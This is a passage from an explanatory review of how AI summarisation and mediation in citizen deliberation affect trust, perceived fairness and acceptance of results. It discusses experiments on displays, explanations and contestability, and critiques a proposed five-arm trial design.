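Somebody still has to set the minimum, because a group can't vote on its rules without already having a rule for voting. Zaghouani leaves open whether a process for choosing the weights could itself meet deliberative standards. Any citizens' assembly has the same difficulty, since it begins with rules that its organisers wrote. This is a reason to publish the starting rules and give participants a way to revise them, but it doesn't make the developer a better person to choose.

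### Involving citizens before the software arrives

In August 2026, Bertelsmann Stiftung published a policy brief based on a joint paper with the OECD. It covers 50 cases of AI in citizen participation across 22 countries and distinguishes nine kinds of use, from translation to facilitating discussions. One of the most widespread is "sense-making", which includes finding patterns in comments and summarising them. So the choice between describing a dispute and smoothing it over already arises in ordinary public consultations.

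The brief recommends that governments set guardrails, build their capacity to use AI responsibly and involve citizens in the design and oversight of these systems. The last recommendation is close to what Alnemr asked for in 2020, and it matters that bodies advising governments now support it. But the examples that Bertelsmann Stiftung highlights are mainly about efficiency and scale. In Cambridge, UK, an AI tool roughly halved the time needed to analyse responses to a consultation in 2024, and in Finland more than 18,000 people took part in a consultation through Polis. Neither figure shows whether citizens had any say in what the software was for.

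The brief lists dependence on proprietary systems, whose code and interfaces only the manufacturer controls, as a risk. This dependence could defeat every method described above. If a council buys a summarising tool with hidden instructions and a fixed goal, residents can vote for Statement B's approach, but staff will be unable to change the tool to follow it. Residents therefore need a say before the council signs the contract, while it can still insist on instructions that they can read and edit.

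## Does oversight lead people to trust and accept the outcome?

In one experiment, people trusted a group decision more after hearing about other participants' experiences, even though the decision went against them. Experiments on explaining an AI's output or letting people change it have had mixed results, and most were done outside deliberation, in settings such as loans and content moderation. Higher trust is also hard to interpret, because people can trust a process that misleads them.

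### Four outcomes that can come apart

Suppose the council closes the shopping street after reading the AI's summary. A researcher who wants to know whether oversight made a difference to Rosa could measure several things:

| Outcome | What the researcher might find out |
|---|---|
| Trust in the system | Would Rosa let the same software summarise her next meeting? |
| Perceived fairness | Does she think the decision came about in a fair way? |
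| Acceptance of an unwelcome result | Does she go along with the closure, or fight it? |
| Ability to notice errors | Does she spot that the summary omits her pharmacy? |

Trust in the software, belief that the process is fair, and acceptance of the outcome can each change without the others. Rosa might think the software summarises well but that a headcount is an unfair test for disabled access. She might find the whole process fair and still fight the closure because she needs her medicine. Or she might accept the closure only because she is tired of arguing.

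Political scientists use the term *losers' consent* for the losing side's acceptance of a decision. It depends partly on *procedural legitimacy*, which means that people accept a decision because they think it was reached fairly. Both differ from satisfaction, which the Stanford platform's participants reported, and from willingness to take part, where the German survey found its "AI penalty".

Only the ability to notice errors shows whether trust is *warranted*, meaning that it rises when the system performs well and falls when it doesn't. In this invented example, residents rate their trust in a summary from 1 to 5. Half of them read an accurate summary, and half read one that leaves out an objection:

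| Design | Accurate summary | Faulty summary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.95 |
| A friendly explanation of the AI | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.45 |
| Links from each sentence to its sources | 4.3 | 3.0 | 3.65 |

Only the links helped residents tell a good summary from a bad one, but researchers who measured average trust alone would reject them in favour of the friendly explanation.

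### An experiment in which everyone lost

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of losers' consent. The researchers recruited 181 people in the United States, aiming for a balance of liberals, moderates and conservatives. Participants voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for domestic over foreign applicants. The final screen showed each participant a group decision that was the opposite of their own vote.

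About half the participants had already talked to an AI voice interviewer for around 45 minutes about their lives and their views on work. An LLM used each transcript to predict how strongly the person would support each proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100, and to pick out relevant personal experiences.

The experiment also varied whether people saw an interactive display of these interviews, which showed each interviewee as a small figure on a map. Interviewees with higher predicted support for the proposal appeared further to the right, and those with more relevant experience appeared higher up. Clicking on a figure opened a short life story, excerpts from the interview and recordings of the person's voice. Participants had to open three profiles, one each with low, medium and high support, and could open more. On average they opened four and listened to six minutes of audio.

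| | Saw the display | Saw only the proposals and results |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an interview | 42 people | 48 people |
| Gave no interview | 44 people | 47 people |

Among people who had given no interview, the display raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations and the sense of understanding how the decisions were made by 0.77. Both effects are fairly large. People who saw the display also rated the other participants as more rational and more worthy of respect. Their views on the policies barely changed, so the display did not raise trust by persuading them that the decisions were right.

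The evidence on acceptance is weaker. Willingness to comply with the decisions, measured by combining five questions, rose by 0.34 standard deviations, but this falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). On the question of whether people would still adhere to decisions they disagreed with, the display made a difference of only 0.14 points, which could easily be due to chance. Participants also didn't have to live under the decisions, so they could say they would comply without ever having to do so.

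The display also did less for people who had given an interview. Adding the study's estimate of how the interview changed the display's effect gives these figures, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Effect of the display without an interview | Effect of the display after an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Understanding how decisions came about | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Willingness to comply | 0.34 | 0.11 |
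| Feeling heard | 0.29 | 0.09 |

Only the difference for trust is statistically significant, but it matters because participants in a real deliberation, like the interviewees, have contributed something. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewees felt more invested and so reacted more negatively when they lost. The interview itself made people feel more heard (by 0.51 standard deviations) but did not significantly raise their trust. If this holds more widely, letting people contribute and then showing them that they lost may raise trust by less than the headline figure.

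It is also unclear which part of the display helped. People without it saw almost nothing except the result, and one of them said even a percentage would have made the result more believable. A plain vote count might have produced some of the gain without recordings or life stories.

The experiment tested showing people one another's experiences, not giving them the power to challenge the AI. The display had a button marked "Disagree with prediction?", and there were errors to object to, since the LLM put people on the wrong side of a proposal about 18 percent of the time. But every version of the display had the button, so its effect is unknown. Using it also could not have changed the decision, which the researchers had already set.

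### Trust in a result fixed in advance

Fulay and colleagues selected which interviewees each participant saw so that the display matched the announced result. From the same set of interviews, they showed supporters of the $30 minimum wage a group with an average predicted support of 41 out of 100, and opponents a group with an average of 63.

This was a sensible way to give everyone a comparable experience of losing, but it means that participants' trust in the votes was misplaced. Among people who had not been interviewed, the display raised agreement with "I trust the legitimacy of the votes that came of this process" by about 1.5 points, in a survey that mostly used seven-point scales. It had a similar effect on people's belief that they understood how participants' opinions had informed the decisions, even though those opinions had played no part in them.

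Follow-up interviews suggest how this happened. Some people who saw the display suspected that the vote percentages "were not real", but one was reassured after hearing their own recording among the profiles. The recordings were genuine, but the selection was misleading, and hearing a genuine recording doesn't show how it was selected. A participant who hadn't seen the display correctly complained that the process was "rigged".

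A dishonest organiser could use the same method to mislead residents, by showing opponents of the street closure mostly moving stories from its supporters, and showing supporters mostly moving stories from its opponents. The stories would be detailed and authentic, but each resident would get a misleading picture of the group. Two neighbours could discover this by comparing screens, as could an auditor with access to all the interviews. Publishing a single map for everyone would make the deception much harder to attempt.

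The experiment by Fulay and colleagues shows that trust can rise substantially in a process that doesn't deserve it. It doesn't show that the display is a bad idea. The experiment did not compare an honest process with a dishonest one, so the display might have raised trust even more if the results had been real.

### Does an explanation help people catch mistakes?

The same gap between feeling informed and being able to judge appears in research on explanations in other settings. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) studied charts that show which factors influenced an AI's prediction, such as a heart attack or a circuit board defect. In August 2026 they recruited 128 people to view seven such charts with and without a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol.

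With the explanation, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The gains were modest but appeared in all seven scenarios, and an earlier test with 63 people and GPT-4o gave similar results.

In the statistical analysis, the gain in reported understanding accounted for 0.24 of the 0.26-point increase in trust. Truss and colleagues did not test people's comprehension or ask them to find errors, so it is unclear whether the added trust reflects better understanding. They acknowledge that a logical-sounding text might create only an illusion of understanding.

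The wording of the explanations is another reason for caution. The researchers had instructed the LLM to end by describing how the chart helps users, including any relevant gains in accuracy. The text about the circuit board reported that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent. Anyone might trust a system more after reading that, whether or not they had understood the chart. An organiser who asks an LLM to explain its own summary could easily get promotional text too.

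Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, did measure whether people resisted wrong advice. They gave 108 people 20 questions each about planning meals with diabetes. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answer:

| AI's suggestion | Right answers that people abandoned | Wrong answers that people corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62 of 1,193 (5%) | 200 of 481 (42%) |
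| Wrong | 94 of 203 (46%) | 19 of 283 (7%) |

When the AI was wrong, people gave up nearly half of the answers they had got right on their own. It is therefore risky to assume that people will object whenever an AI's text contradicts them, although a participant who knows what she said in a meeting should be harder to mislead than someone guessing about carbohydrates.

Participants then received one of six kinds of help, such as a written explanation, a picture of what the AI had paid attention to, or the AI's stated level of confidence. Only 18 people tried each kind. Seeing the AI's confidence level made their answers more accurate. The paper's abstract reports that written explanations led to better decisions, but its results section reports this for visual ones instead. Asking people reflective questions or having them state their own confidence didn't clearly improve accuracy.

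Even within this survey, whether the system appeared to have an effect depended on which rating was used. After using the system with written explanations, people rated it as more reliable than before (5.6 against 4.7 out of 7), but their trust did not rise (4.9 against 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance).

### Does it help to let people change the result?

*Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) argues that explaining an AI's decision may not be enough if people have no option to contest it. According to procedural justice theory, people judge a process partly by whether they have a voice in it, and an explanation alone may not give them one.

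In the study closest to group deliberation, *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain et al., 2019), an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Participants saw an explanation of the algorithm's fairness standards and of how it calculated each person's share, and could then adjust the division together. Explaining the standards alone did not make the division seem fairer, and explaining the shares had mixed effects. Letting the group adjust the division consistently made it seem fairer.

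Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to what people learned by moving goods around themselves, which showed them that no division would please everyone. They could also adjust the result to circumstances the algorithm did not account for. Residents who edited a group statement together might similarly learn that no decision about the closure would please everyone. But moving an item from one person to another is easier than agreeing on a sentence, and a laboratory group has less at stake than a neighbourhood.

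A little control may be enough to change how people behave. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) states in its full title that people will use imperfect algorithms "if they can (even slightly) modify them". The study measured whether people chose to rely on an algorithm when making forecasts, which is different from accepting a decision that somebody else has made. If a slight adjustment is enough to persuade people, organisers can gain their support more easily but have little incentive to offer more oversight.

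The evidence on appeals is less encouraging. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) tested several ways to appeal against a social media platform's decision to remove content. None made the decision seem fairer or more trustworthy than having no appeal, or increased people's sense of control. People used their appeals to dispute the decision, but also to raise wider issues, such as the purpose of content moderation and the use of automation. A form for challenging one clause of a group statement would probably also attract complaints about the AI's goal.

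However, *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) found that in an imagined loan application, the option to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Explanations improved people's view of the information they had received, and adding human oversight had no detectable effect. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that explanation and contestability have different effects, so an organiser probably can't substitute one for the other.

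### Why do the results diverge?

An explanation can work as intended and still lower trust, because it may reveal bad news. If Rosa learns that the software dropped her objection because fewer than three people raised it, she may trust the summary less, with good reason. A table of who got what can show someone that she did worse than her neighbours. Explanations of fair and unfair processes should have opposite effects on trust, so a study that averages over both may find no effect.

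Whether people win or lose also affects how they judge the process. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) reports that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and that this effect was larger than that of telling them the algorithm was biased against certain groups. If residents who win an appeal say that the process was fair, they may just be pleased with the result. Fulay and colleagues avoided this problem by having every participant lose. Future studies of appeals need a similar safeguard, such as reporting the ratings of people whose appeals failed.

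People can also have control in name only. The people dividing goods saw the result change as they moved things around, whereas a social media user who sends an appeal may reasonably doubt that anyone will read it. In deliberation, a "disagree" button may trigger a recount, alert staff or do nothing. Zaghouani warns that transparency can become performative if institutions add such features without responding to what participants say. Studies should therefore report how many objections changed the text as well as how many people had the right to object.

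A right may reassure people even if they never use it. Few Habermolt users corrected their agents' opinions, but the others might have trusted the site more because they knew they could. Comparing people who made corrections with those who didn't wouldn't settle this, since the two groups probably differ in other ways. A better method is to give a random half of participants the right to make corrections and compare everyone in that half, including those who never use it, with everyone in the other half.

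Suppose half the participants are given the right to make corrections, 9 percent of them use it, and average trust in that half is 0.3 points higher on a five-point scale. If the gain came only from those who used the right, their trust would have to rise by about 3.3 points on average (0.3 ÷ 0.09), which is hardly believable, so most of it would have to come from people who never used the right. Their added trust is justified if the right works when someone needs it, but the survey result would be the same if corrections had no effect. The researchers would also have to check what happened to the corrections people made.

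### A trial with five arms

Zaghouani proposes an experiment that would test these mechanisms in deliberation itself. It compares the full design from the earlier sections, in which participants can trace and challenge each clause, with four alternatives:

| Arm | What participants get |
|---|---|
| Human facilitation | A trained moderator |
| Basic AI mediation | AI-written group statements, with no provenance and no veto |
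| Full design | Provenance, challenges and a final vote |
| Full design without provenance | They can challenge a clause but can't see its sources |
| Full design without contestability | They can see the sources but can't challenge a clause |

Each arm would have 150 people, 750 in total, in sessions of about an hour. Zaghouani estimates the cost at $11,000 to $15,000, most of it for paying participants. The outcomes would include support for the final statement, procedural justice and trust, measured with established survey scales, and how many challenges different groups made and won. Human raters would judge whether the statements represented people fairly.

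The last two arms are the most informative. If people rate the full design as more legitimate than the version without provenance, displaying the sources adds to its perceived legitimacy. Zaghouani leaves open whether this display would raise or erode trust. Both are plausible, since the links could show Rosa either that her words shaped the statement or that they didn't.

However, the trial needs a sixth arm that uses the full design without provenance or contestability. Removing only provenance measures its effect when people can also challenge the text, but not when they can't. Basic AI mediation can't serve as the comparison because it also differs from the full design in other ways, such as how the system selects statements. With the sixth arm, researchers could test whether seeing the sources helps only when people can act on what they see, as the argument about voice predicts.

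The sample may also be too small. Zaghouani calculates that 64 people per arm are enough to detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, and raises the number to 150 to allow comparisons between subgroups. With 150 per arm, the trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.32. But removing one feature may have a smaller effect. Each arm would need about 485 people to detect an effect of 0.18, which is the display's estimated effect on trust among Fulay's interviewees.

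These calculations treat participants as independent, but people in the same discussion influence one another. If the 150 people in an arm met in groups of five, and a tenth of the variation in trust were between groups, the effective sample size would be:

150 ÷ [1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1] ≈ 107

Larger groups would reduce it further. The researchers would therefore need to settle the group size before deciding how many people to recruit.

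Zaghouani also recommends hiding from participants, where feasible, whether a human or an AI mediated their discussion, so that their opinions of AI don't affect their ratings. That makes sense for comparing the quality of the statements, but it is poorly suited to a test of transparency, because a participant who can open the sources behind each clause will probably guess that software produced the links. It would be better to tell everyone in the AI arms what the system does and keep only the outside raters unaware of which arm a statement came from.

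The proposed measures would not test whether participants can notice errors. Auditors would check the links between clauses and contributions, but no participant would see a statement that the researchers knew to be wrong. The researchers could test this by altering half the statements, for example by removing an objection that someone in the group had raised, and asking everyone to mark anything missing or false. Afterwards they would have to reveal the change and restore the original text.

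The researchers would also need to count false alarms. If people with access to the sources flagged 60 percent of the altered statements but also 50 percent of the accurate ones, they would mostly have become more suspicious. If they flagged 60 percent of the altered statements but only 10 percent of the accurate ones, that would show they could tell the difference.
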